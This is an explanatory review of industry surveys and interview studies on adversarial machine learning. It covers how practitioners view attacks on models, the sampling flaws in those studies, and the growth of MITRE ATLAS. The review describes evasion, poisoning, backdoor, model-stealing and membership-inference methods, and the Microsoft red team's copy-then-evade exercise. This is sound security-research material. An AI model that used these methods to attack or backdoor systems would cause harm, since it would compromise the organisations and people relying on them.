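# Industry surveys on adversarial machine learning as a security priority

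## The attacks, the defenses and what a survey can measure

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defenses against them. A machine learning system is software whose behavior comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers collect training data, such as e-mails that people have labeled "spam" or "not spam", adjust a model until its answers match the labels, and then deploy it on new inputs. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can change what the model learns, and one who can choose the inputs can look for ones that the model gets wrong.

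Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, counted more than 11,000 academic papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024. Far fewer works study how companies view it. That research goes back to Comissoneru, Swann and Xia (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, who interviewed people at 28 organizations, and it continues through a handful of interview studies and surveys up to 2026. The respondents are practitioners, meaning people who build, deploy, secure or manage machine learning systems for an organization.

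### The attacks

Researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, like any customer of an online service. Many cases fall between these two.

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. For example, a spammer might pad a message with ordinary office vocabulary until the filter lets it through. An attacker with white-box access can use the model's parameters to compute how each small change to an input x moves the answer. The attacker then looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model F give a chosen wrong answer t, that is, minimizes ‖δ‖ subject to F(x + δ) = t. A black-box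 attacker sends in variants and learns from the responses, typically using fewer than 1,000 variants with recent methods, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and submit the result to the real target, since adversarial examples often work on more than one model.

Real attackers may fool a model without using mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made merely by cropping, masking or blurring images. Surveys could miss such attacks, because a practitioner who associates adversarial examples with calculated pixel noise may not think to report a cropped logo.

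A physical adversarial example is an object, sticker, sign or light pattern made to fool a model that takes input from a camera or other sensor. The best-known demonstrations are printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade or mislead facial recognition, and black and white stickers that caused a classifier to misread road signs. The attacker only has to put the example in front of the sensor and needs no access to the company's computers. But the pattern must still work when the distance, angle and light change, and the attacker usually needs a model to practice on while designing it.

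A poisoning attack tampers with training data or labels so that the trained model performs badly or as the attacker wants. If a mail provider retrains its spam filter on what users report, a spammer with thousands of accounts can report junk as legitimate. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of e-mails to try to corrupt Gmail's filter. The attacker needs some influence over the training data but does not have to break into the system to get it. Most known cases involve systems that keep learning from what the public sends them.

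A backdoor is a hidden pattern planted in training that makes the model misbehave only when the pattern appears in an input. For example, a face recognition system on an office door might work normally, except that it identifies anyone wearing one particular style of sunglasses as the managing director and lets them in. The attacker usually needs access to the training data and, later, to the deployed system to show it the pattern. A supplier who delivers an already corrupted model does not need access to the customer's data.

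Model stealing means copying a model's behavior by querying it and training another model on its answers. A rival could submit descriptions of thousands of invented houses to a paid valuation service and train an imitation on the prices it returns. An attacker may also use the copy to practice for a later evasion attack.

Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, learning that a neighbor's record was in the training data reveals the neighbor's diagnosis. The simplest method works because models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones. The attacker submits the record, or a good approximation of it, measures the error in the model's output, and guesses "member" if the error falls below a threshold.

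Chatbots and other generative systems have brought further attacks, mainly prompt injection, in which instructions inserted into a text redirect the model that processes it. But most of the surveys concern predictive models, which classify or estimate. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT from their questionnaire for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*.

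### The defenses

Some defenses change the model. In adversarial training, for example, developers generate adversarial examples during training and add them with the correct labels, so that the model learns to get them right. Training with stronger attacks makes the model more robust. The method requires extra computing and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Adversarial training comes without a guarantee, and empirical defenses like it have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues report that two researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that another team later circumvented 13 published defenses by designing attacks around each of them. Certified defenses come with a proof. Randomized smoothing, for instance, adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer, which provably stays the same for any change to the input within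 a calculated radius. The certificate typically covers only some inputs and only changes of a specified kind and size, and these defenses also reduce accuracy. Differential privacy offers a comparable guarantee against membership inference by limiting how much any single record can affect the trained model, but it does not protect against model stealing.

How much accuracy a firm will give up depends on the consequences of its errors. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) spoke with a practitioner in government finance who ruled out any loss of accuracy because errors in financial models lose money.

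The other family of defenses is ordinary security around the model:

- access control over training data, parameters and queries, including limits on how many queries a customer may send
- checks on inputs and on where training data came from
- monitoring of the model's accuracy and of unusual patterns of use
- human review of doubtful or costly decisions
- an incident plan that settles who takes the model offline and what replaces it

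These measures leave the model unchanged, and they catch some attacks better than others. Routine accuracy figures can reveal poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, but not one forged photograph among a million inputs. Query limits slow down model stealing, though a patient attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. Access control doesn't stop an attacker who is a paying customer authorized to use the system. Mink and colleagues describe a practitioner who mistakenly trusted the security team's general protections to cover attacks on models too, at a firm whose clients could query models trained on sensitive financial data.

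A survey question about "defenses" can refer to technical methods for protecting a model or to any practice that protects the organization using it. A bank whose staff check every large transfer by hand has a defense against evasion, even if nobody there has heard of adversarial training.

### What counts as an attack

Attacks on machine learning differ from attackers' use of AI. A criminal who clones a voice to talk an accountant into a payment uses AI, but the target is a person. Some incidents involve both, as when someone uses a deepfake, an AI-generated likeness, to fool a face recognition model. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for unemployment benefits, with methods that included masks, other people's photographs and deepfakes. If a poll asks managers whether they worry about "AI threats", readers can't tell which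 kind of threat those who answer yes had in mind.

Deliberate attacks also differ from accidental failures. A camera system may misread a stop sign because of stickers designed to fool it, or because of snow. Vassilev and colleagues exclude plain inaccuracy from their taxonomy, along with conventional cyberattacks on the computers that host a model. Practitioners make these distinctions less clearly. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees used "data threats" to mean drift, the gradual change of incoming data away from the data the model was trained on. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) describes how a participant might begin a sentence talking about evasion and end it talking about cryptographic keys.

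### Four questions, four answers

Researchers can ask a company whether an attack is relevant to it (concern), whether it has met one (experience), whether an outsider could carry one out (access) and what it has done in response (defense). The 2023 questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues shows how wording can separate these topics. For concern, respondents rated the relevance of their product's security from 1 to 100. For access, they marked training data, model parameters and outputs each as accessible to third parties, under access control or not accessible, and estimated how many queries a third party could make. For experience, they were asked, "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI-based workflows, products or systems?" That question came from *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners.

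A hypothetical insurer lets customers upload photographs of damaged cars and uses a model to estimate the repair cost. A researcher contacts the insurer's head of data science.

| Question | Answer | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern: how relevant are attacks? | 15 out of 100 | Fraud belongs to another department |
| Experience: have you met one? | No | The fraud team caught two retouched photographs last year and filed them as ordinary fraud |
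| Access: could an outsider do it? | Yes | Any policyholder can upload pictures and read the estimate, without limit |
| Defense: what have you done? | Nothing | An adjuster inspects every claim above 2,000 euros, which nobody there regards as machine learning security |

All four answers are honest, but the firm will look unconcerned, unharmed, exposed or undefended depending on which one a researcher publishes. None of them records the adjuster's work. The answer on access is also incomplete. The head of data science would probably mark the training data as inaccessible, yet the company retrains its model on past claims, and customers supplied the pictures in those claims.

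Experience is the hardest of the four to measure, because victims can report only the attacks they notice. Detecting adversarial examples reliably is, in theory, as hard as classifying them correctly, so the firms that answer "no" may include some that missed an attack as well as those that nobody attacked. Grosse and colleagues tried to separate the two groups in 2023 by asking respondents how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered around the middle of the scale, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative. The word "circumvention" could instead lead to overreporting, since it could also cover an employee who sidesteps a tedious approval step.

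### Who answers

Interviews and questionnaires suit different purposes. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people for an average of 80 minutes each and stopped when no new themes came up, a point researchers call saturation. They wanted to find out which obstacles exist, and they say they did not try to measure how common each one is. A count such as "nine of 21" therefore describes only the people interviewed. Interviews do let researchers follow up on answers. One practitioner, whose company offered its models through a public interface, believed that adversarial examples required access to the company's internal systems. In a questionnaire, that belief would have appeared as a low risk rating, and the mistake behind it would have stayed hidden. Several interviewees misunderstood the attacks even after hearing a definition with examples, and correcting them took a detailed discussion that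 an online form cannot provide.

Questionnaires reach more people and ask everyone the same questions, so the answers can be counted. Whether the counts apply to companies in general depends on how the respondents came to take part. Nobody has a list of all firms that use machine learning, so researchers can't sample them at random and rely instead on convenience samples, made up of people they can reach. Those people then decide whether to reply, so the respondents are also self-selected.

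Uneven response rates can skew a survey's estimate of how many firms have been attacked. Suppose that 10% of firms have suffered an attack and that those firms are three times as likely as others to answer a survey about attacks. They will then make up 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%, of the replies. If legal departments instead tell victims to keep quiet, so that they answer only a third as often as everyone else, their share drops below 4%. Collecting more replies in the same way would not correct either figure.

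Both pressures are visible in the studies. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 people through posters at a cybersecurity conference and a message board for their university's alumni. Nine had worked in security, and the paper reported that concern about attacks was associated with a security background. If that holds more widely, recruiting at a security conference inflates reported concern. But the evidence is thin. The p-values for security education and security work were 0.017 and 0.035, and with six such tests, neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple testing. In the other direction, Bieringer and colleagues approached two large multinationals, and both declined after internal risk assessments. The researchers turned to start-ups, and all 15 of their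 interviewees worked at firms with fewer than 200 employees.

Mink and colleagues tried to limit self-selection by leaving security out of their job advertisement and paying $89 per interview, but they recruited on a freelancing platform, whose members may not resemble permanent staff. Grosse and colleagues did not pay participants in 2023 and recruited through personal contacts, social media, LinkedIn and Slack groups, including one devoted to machine learning security. They give a margin of error of about 6% for their 271 respondents. This is the result of the standard formula, 1.96 × √(0.25/271), which accounts for random sampling error but not for bias in who chose to reply. They found that their respondents' gender, age and education matched those in a large survey by the data science platform Kaggle well, but people who care about security may still have been more likely to take part.

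Finally, these studies count people rather than firms, so a share of respondents is not a share of firms. Seven of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 interviewees, for example, came from three companies. Even a random sample of practitioners would give large data science teams more weight than small ones.

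## Microsoft's interviews with 28 organizations (2020)

In the study that began this line of research, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and seven Microsoft colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organizations to learn how far they protected their machine learning systems, whether they could detect attacks and how they would respond. They concluded that most of the organizations were not equipped to do any of these things. They also listed security practices that ordinary software had and machine learning lacked.

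### The sample and the method

Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were small or medium-sized. The researchers counted 22 in security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, government, consulting and banking. The other six worked in social media analytics, publishing, agriculture, urban planning, food processing and translation. Most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe. The researchers chose only organizations with fairly mature investments in machine learning, and the sample included no start-ups.

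At each organization, Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. At some, one person did both jobs. The paper reports one answer per organization and doesn't explain how the interviewers handled disagreements between the two. It also doesn't describe how they found the organizations or how long the interviews lasted.

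Sixteen organizations built their models with free toolkits such as TensorFlow, PyTorch or Keras. Ten used machine learning as a service, meaning ready-made models that a cloud provider such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google runs for its customers. Two built their systems from scratch.

Large organizations with mature machine learning and a professional interest in security are probably better prepared than the average firm. If few of them had defenses, defenses were probably no more common among smaller firms in other fields. Levels of concern cannot be generalized in the same way, because a cybersecurity company may have good reason to fear attacks that a food processor can ignore. Microsoft sells cloud machine learning and security products, so it had a commercial interest in finding that organizations need help. Respondents may also have found it natural to ask a large supplier for more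 support.

### Knowledge, staff and defenses

All 28 organizations said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but few had acted on it. Five said they had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Six, all large organizations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst named targeted phishing e-mails and malware as the top threat and said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

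Three organizations said they secured their machine learning systems, 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction reports that 25 of 28 organizations lack the right tools, while its findings section reports 22 of 25. Counting the three government bodies as lacking tools gives the first figure.

The difference is small. Of the organizations that answered, 88% lacked tools. Of all 28, between 79% and 89% did, depending on how the three government bodies would have answered. But the less accurate version became better known. Microsoft used it in its October 2020 blog post *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think*, and the trade publication SecurityWeek repeated it from there.

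The wording is a bigger problem. In the table of results, the question is whether the organization secures its machine learning systems today, but the text describes organizations that lack the right tools. A firm that restricts access to its model but can't test it against adversarial examples could truthfully say both that it secures the system and that it lacks the right tools. Some of the 22 organizations may therefore have ordinary security measures around their models.

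Some respondents thought somebody else had already dealt with the problem. Many security analysts expected the algorithms in popular toolkits to be secure against adversarial manipulation. Comissoneru and colleagues suggest that these analysts were used to traditional software, where they could assume that a library from Google or Facebook had been security tested. One customer of a cloud service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. These expectations help explain how an organization can call AI security important but assign nobody to it.

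One machine learning engineer did not expect any system to be immune to spoofing, and asked for its expected performance, its likely failures and the worst possible outcome rather than a guarantee. An engineer could use that information to decide whether an imperfect defense was worth its cost.

The paper covers the 28 organizations' concerns and defenses, but does not report how many had been attacked or whether outsiders could reach their data and models. Microsoft supported the title of its blog post with other evidence. It said it had seen a notable increase in attacks on commercial systems over four years, but gave no figures. It also cited a forecast by the market research firm Gartner that 30% of AI cyberattacks through 2022 would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. The forecast is for a share of attacks, so it does not show how common they are.

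### Which attack would hurt most

The interviewers went through a list of 11 attacks with each organization and asked it to choose the single attack that would affect it most.

| Attack | Organizations naming it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Physical adversarial examples | 0 |
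| Reprogramming the system | 0 |
| Malicious provider recovering training data | 0 |
| Attack on the machine learning supply chain | 0 |
| Exploiting software dependencies | 0 |

Model inversion means using a model's answers to reconstruct private information from its training data. Reprogramming means making a model perform a task its owner did not intend.

The answers add up to 29, although only 28 organizations took part and each could choose only one answer. The table of industries also adds up to 29, because it lists 23 organizations in security-sensitive fields while the text gives 22. The paper also quotes "a large retail organization", but lists no retailer among the industries. An organization may have been left out of some counts or counted twice. One answer more or less would not change the order much.

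The small sample is a greater limitation. If organizations in general were equally likely to name poisoning or model stealing, a random sample in which 16 organizations named one of the two would still split 10 to 6, or more unevenly, about 45% of the time. So the study is weak evidence that poisoning worries organizations more than model stealing does. The evidence that poisoning worries them more than adversarial examples do is stronger, since a split of 10 to 2, or a more uneven one, would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

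It is also unclear how carefully the organizations chose. Only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, so most of the others were probably judging attacks they had just heard described. People in that position may choose an attack because they can recall an example of it. Comissoneru and colleagues suspect that this happened with poisoning, because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public. In 2016 users fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. A financial technology company that used machine learning to suggest products to its customers mentioned Tay and worried about inappropriate recommendations. Grosse and colleagues took up poisoning again in their 2022 survey of 139 practitioners.

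"Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives" says that organizations care most about attacks that could breach privacy, and cites a bank that wanted to protect information about clients and employees but had no plan for doing so. This reading of the ranking is partly doubtful. The two attacks that most directly expose personal data, model inversion and membership inference, received seven votes together, three fewer than poisoning. Including model stealing would raise the total to 13, but the retailer who spoke about it was worried about a proprietary algorithm, which is intellectual property.

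The categories also overlap, because an attacker may use several of these methods in sequence. Microsoft found that attackers use stolen models for evasion rather than stealing them as an end in itself. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training company, describes how Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks the company's systems to test them, did this in 2020. The team sent enough queries to an internal model that decided on requests for cloud resources to build a working copy of it. They then looked for inputs that the copy got wrong and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. An organization that feared this kind of attack could have named either model stealing or adversarial examples, but the question allowed only one answer.

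### The zero for physical attacks

No organization named physical adversarial examples. The question asked only for the top threat, so the count would have been zero even if all 28 organizations had ranked physical attacks second. The result therefore doesn't show that industry is unconcerned about them. Comissoneru and colleagues report that the idea resonated with respondents, and suggest that it ranked low because none of the organizations had physical products such as cars or drones. Firms that make vehicles or camera systems could well answer differently.

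Even a random sample of 28 organizations would leave considerable uncertainty. If 5% of all organizations would name physical attacks as their top threat, the chance that nobody in the sample does so is about 24% (0.95^28). If 10% would, the chance is about 5% (0.90^28), the conventional threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. A result of zero is therefore compatible with a true share of up to about 10%.

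The actual sample was not random, and it left out the firms most exposed to physical attacks. The calculation gives no upper limit for carmakers, and the study provides no evidence about them.

The other zeros may also be misleading. Nobody named the supply chain or software dependencies, although 26 of the 28 organizations built their systems on other people's toolkits or cloud services. Many of their security analysts believed those toolkits were already secure, so the low ranking may reflect misplaced trust.

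### What ordinary software had and machine learning lacked

The second half of the paper compares machine learning with the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for finding and fixing security flaws during software development. Microsoft created it after the CodeRed worm of July 2001, which exploited a one-line error in the company's web server. In January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired its developers with security experts to fix known bugs. The resulting practices spread to other companies, and Comissoneru and colleagues count 122 organizations that use them in some form.

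The paper credits the process with a 45% drop in reported vulnerabilities from Windows XP to Windows Vista and a 91% drop from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the process from that of other changes between versions. Still, all 28 organizations knew the process, which made it a convenient standard, and the paper identifies 12 gaps against it.

| Stage | Missing for machine learning | Equivalent in ordinary software |
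|---|---|---|
| Development | Catalogue of attacks | MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' methods |
| Development | Secure coding practices | Established rules for languages such as C, Java and Python |
| Development | Code analysis | Tools that look for flaws with or without running the program |
| Development | Logging | Records of important events, sent to a central system |
| Development | Detection and monitoring | Detection rules in a common format that analysts can share |
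| Deployment | Automated security tests | Checks at each step from new code to release |
| Deployment | Red teaming | Independent teams that try to break into the system |
| Deployment | Transparency centers | Secure sites where outsiders can inspect source code |
| Under attack | Tracking and scoring of vulnerabilities | CVE numbers and severity scores out of 10 |
| Under attack | Incident response | Removing infected machines from the network |
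| Under attack | Forensics | Examining a machine to find the cause |
| Under attack | Repair | Regular patches |

Closing some of these gaps mainly took effort. For example, tools for testing models against adversarial examples already existed, but somebody had to extend them to other attacks and build them into the release process.

The gaps in the last stage are harder to close, because the usual remedies do not work as well for machine learning systems. A company can disconnect an infected laptop, but taking a model offline may break other systems that depend on its output. Investigators don't know what to preserve after an attack, because the cause could lie in the training data, the model file, the queries or the surrounding software. A customer of a cloud service may have access to only some of these.

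Repairing a model is difficult too. Microsoft could switch Tay off, but a firm can't easily withdraw a model that runs on customers' devices. A retrained model may perform worse, and the same adversarial examples may still fool it.

### From the wish for a catalogue to MITRE ATLAS

The first gap on the list received the quickest response. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalog where security analysts can look up a method of attack, the groups known to use it and ways to detect it. "Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives" proposed a similar catalog of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK so that analysts could find all attacks in one place. It also recommended that researchers register each new attack there when they published it.

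In October 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and, by MITRE's count, 11 other organizations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. The 11 included Airbus and Bosch, two manufacturers of the kind missing from the interviews. In spring 2021 a larger group prepared a second version. According to MITRE, the group chose a stronger name, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), to encourage adoption.

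ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK. Its "tactics" are an attacker's goals at each stage, its "techniques" are ways of reaching them, and its case studies trace particular attacks step by step. Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, because an attacker who breaks into a company to reach a model begins like any other intruder. The other two are specific to AI. One is gaining access to the model, which ranges from sending it queries to obtaining its parameters. The other is preparing the attack, for example by training a copy of the model or crafting adversarial examples.

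The catalogue has grown quickly. The table combines the launch notes from MITRE (2021), the release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and counts for 2026 from CyberDefenders and the certification body EC-Council.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 47 | – | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 112 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 170 | 35 | 57 |

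These numbers do not measure how often attacks happen. CyberDefenders calls the case studies real attacks on real systems, but its examples include the exercise by Microsoft's red team and researchers' demonstrations against malware detectors. Since September 2025, MITRE has labeled each technique by the strength of the evidence for its use. The lowest label, "feasible", means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A security team can use the labels to set aside attacks that nobody has shown outside a laboratory, which the respondents in 2020 could not easily do.

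Much of the recent growth also concerns systems that did not exist when Microsoft conducted its interviews. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies, including five banks, that helped add or update more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies. The project aimed in part to expand coverage of language models and of AI agents, which act with little human supervision. A firm that uses a model to score loans gains less from these additions than one might expect from the totals.

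The ATLAS catalogue includes physical attacks, although they scored zero in the ranking. A copy of its data kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, has an entry that covers disguises, decoys, adversarial patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts, and laser pointers and light bulbs that interfere with sensors.

MITRE has also begun to extend ATT&CK itself, the solution Microsoft's researchers preferred. Version 20, released on October 13, 2026, added techniques for attacking AI and for using AI in attacks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) lists prompt injection and data theft through AI agents among the additions. ATLAS remains the specialized catalogue for attacks such as model stealing and poisoning.

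It is less clear how many companies use the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) placed it under "Assess", the software consultancy's category for things worth exploring but not yet ready to recommend generally. Thoughtworks found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. This supports the original case for a catalogue, though it comes from one consultancy's experience with its clients.

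### The other gaps since 2020

Progress on the remaining gaps has been uneven. Vulnerability tracking improved within months. Microsoft reported that the first CVE number for a machine learning component in a commercial product was assigned in 2020. In the same year, the CERT center at Carnegie Mellon University issued its first note warning that attackers could make many machine learning systems misclassify inputs at will. Microsoft also published criteria for ranking the severity of attacks on models, and guidance for developers on threat modeling. These gave security analysts some references to consult, but one CVE number fell far short of the routine registration that the authors wanted.

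The 2020 study names only one company, Facebook, that had set up an AI red team. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that let an organization rehearse a prompt injection attack on its own chatbot, with a choice of models. They also report a first "rapid response" analysis of a new AI security incident, which partly supplies the missing guidance on incidents. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025), a paper for the SANS security institute, found that automated tests during the build stage can evaluate how well a model's guidelines hold up against prompt injection. All of this testing work concerns chatbots, while the organizations in the 2020 study were worried about poisoned data and stolen models.

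Monitoring seems to have advanced least. CyberDefenders says that most teams still neither log model queries in a way that would reveal model stealing nor watch for the drops in confidence that can accompany evasion. The company sells training in this area and cites no survey, so its claim is weak evidence of how common the problem is. If the claim is right, many firms still could not tell a researcher whether anyone had attacked their models.

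The case for closing this gap has become stronger. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. A company that follows this model must monitor and repair its system for as long as it runs, and these are two of the practices that Comissoneru and colleagues found missing.

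## How developers picture attacks on their systems (2021 and 2022)

Microsoft's interviewers asked organizations which attack would hurt them most, but the ranking shows little about how respondents thought each attack worked. Two European studies examined this more directly. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) asked 15 practitioners to draw their systems and explain how somebody might attack them. It appeared under a longer title in 2022 at SOUPS, a conference on usable security. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) used a questionnaire to find out which attacks and defenses practitioners knew.

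A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works. It is incomplete but fairly stable, and people act on it. For example, someone who thinks a thermostat works like a tap will turn it to the maximum to warm a room faster. In security, a wrong mental model can lead people to protect the wrong part of a system.

### Fifteen people at a whiteboard

The 15 participants worked at small European organizations in healthcare, cybersecurity, business intelligence, computer vision and a few other fields. Eight were managers. Of the 14 who returned a background questionnaire, nine had doctorates and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning, but only six had attended any on security. They averaged 6.6 correct answers on an eight-question machine learning quiz, compared with about 2.7 expected from guessing, so a weak grasp of machine learning doesn't explain their mistakes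 about attacks.

Each interview lasted about 40 minutes and took place online, with a shared digital whiteboard. Participants described a current project and drew its pipeline, the sequence of steps from collecting data to running the finished model. The interviewers then asked about security problems, where in the pipeline these began, what an attacker would want and which countermeasures the company used. They showed short descriptions of evasion, poisoning and membership inference only after these questions. If participants considered an attack relevant, they added it to their drawing in a different color, so the researchers could compare the attacks people thought of unprompted with those they recognized.

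The drawings varied widely. One participant in business intelligence marked some attacks before seeing the descriptions and more afterward. Another marked the input and output of the pipeline, explaining that a competitor could corrupt the labeled data and a customer could send the model large numbers of queries. A participant in human resources drew an attack as three arrows from one component to the next, showing how tampered data would travel through the system. One in healthcare drew no attacks, and the only red mark on that drawing was a star next to the most important component.

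Participants rated their knowledge of a list of attacks after the interview, so that the list would not influence their earlier answers. Most had heard of the common attacks. Only one claimed to be "familiar" with any of them (evasion), but the questionnaire reserved that answer for respondents who could write down the mathematics.

### Where ordinary security and attacks on models blend

Bieringer and colleagues found that participants often did not clearly distinguish attacks on models from ordinary security problems such as stolen passwords.

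| Attack under discussion | What the participant thought it would take | What it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Knowing how and where the company runs the model, and which keys it uses | An altered input |
| Membership inference | Logging in to the company's computers | Queries to the model |
| Backdoor | Malicious Python modules | Tampered training data |
| Poisoning | Getting through Google's cloud infrastructure | Data that a user uploads |

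Three of these participants imagined an intruder who first has to break in. An attacker may do that, but the attacks in the last column need only the model's ordinary inputs and data sources. The answer about Python modules used "backdoor" in the sense it had in software security long before researchers applied it to training data. Malicious modules are a real danger, so the answer was reasonable, although the interviewers had not meant to ask about them.

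The paper doesn't report how many of the 15 blended the two subjects. The answers on evasion and membership inference also came from colleagues at the same healthcare company, who may have picked up the same view from each other.

Participants did not treat attacks on machine learning as fully interchangeable with ordinary security threats. Code theft came up seven times, six of them alongside model stealing. But of the 11 participants who mentioned data breaches, only two also mentioned membership inference, which came up three times in all.

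Participants also took attacks on models less seriously than password theft and network intrusion, which they accepted as routine. Four assigned responsibility for attacks on models to somebody else, such as a client or another team, and seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability. One healthcare participant could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the company's model.

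### Defenses they named and attacks they had met

All 13 participants who named any defenses included an ordinary one, such as encryption, passwords or running code in isolation. A participant in video surveillance described a server that could send data out but accepted no connections from the internet.

Eight participants named a measure that makes attacks on models harder, though they had often adopted it for other reasons. Five had people check data or results, but only two connected this with security. One of these two said the company did not blindly trust user feedback and would have to check the data by hand. Three used interpretable models, one of them deliberately as a defense. Another participant's company avoided generating text automatically because adversaries might abuse it.

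Retraining is a more doubtful defense. One participant's system added inputs that the model was unsure about to the training data, to improve the next version. The researchers count retraining as a defense because it can make an attacker's work harder. But it can also allow poisoning if outsiders supply the inputs and nobody checks the labels carefully. Nine of the 15 participants believed that they had effective defenses in place, but the study did not test whether they were right.

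The clearest report of actual attacks came from a participant in cybersecurity, who had seen "plenty of cases" of criminals getting around AI systems. The criminals committed partly automated fraud by exploiting gaps "in the AI or the processes", probably without knowing that researchers had a name for this. The report is good evidence that attackers target systems containing machine learning, but weaker evidence that they attack the models themselves, because the participant did not distinguish gaps in the AI from gaps in the processes.

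### A workflow rather than a model

The other main finding is that most participants thought they were protecting a sequence of steps, whereas academic papers usually study attacks on a single model in isolation. Eleven of the 15 described such a sequence, six mentioned several uses of machine learning or several pipelines, and five placed the pipeline within a larger product. Twelve drew parts that the researchers had not expected, such as databases and equipment for capturing data.

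Many participants drew a sequence of steps, but the interview encouraged this. The researchers asked them which pipeline they used and had them draw it before discussing threats. The databases and surrounding products that participants included are better evidence, because the researchers had not specifically asked for them.

The participants' view also matches how companies build these systems. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), a position paper by academics and industry researchers, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues point out that a model is only one component of a system. Network intrusion detection software, for example, may handle traffic that matches a known attack without using machine learning. An adversarial example that fools the model would fail if another component caught it first. An attacker may also be able to reach the same goal without touching the model.

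Participants who saw the whole workflow did not always analyze threats usefully. One cybersecurity participant, asked to specify an attack, spoke of "internal threats, external threats" and of people interfering with communication. A healthcare participant first said that all the countermeasures were in the programming interface, then had to check the documentation before describing them. Neither answer had the detail a developer needs to say which input an outsider controls and what happens to it next.

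### A questionnaire for 83 practitioners

Boenisch and colleagues first ran a pilot in which 41 people at AI companies and 32 students described threats and defenses in their own words. They compiled a list of four attacks and 14 defenses from these answers. This reduced the risk of testing people on terms that only researchers used.

The main survey ran from July to October 2020. The researchers advertised it through their institutions and on social media, and did not pay respondents. Of the 1,471 people who opened the link, 94 finished, and removing the students left 83 practitioners. Most worked in Europe, and 49 had at most three years' experience with machine learning. 54 worked at companies with more than 200 employees, unlike the interviewees in the whiteboard study.

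Later papers disagree about the size of this sample. Grosse and colleagues, in their survey of 139 practitioners, correctly give it as 83. Kakkad and colleagues write that the researchers interviewed 72 participants, but the study used an online questionnaire and reports no group of 72. The closest figure is 73, the number of both employed respondents and completed pilot questionnaires, but neither explains the discrepancy.

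For each attack, respondents said whether they had implemented protection against it, knew of it but had implemented none, or were unfamiliar with it. A similar question covered the 14 defenses. The questionnaire explained every item in a sentence or two so that people could recognize an attack even if they did not know its name.

About 24% of respondents had never heard of any of the four attacks. For each attack, more than half knew of it, and between 10% and 20% had taken measures against it. The paper's text describes this last group as having "implemented an attack", but the survey question and the results chart's caption are both about protection.

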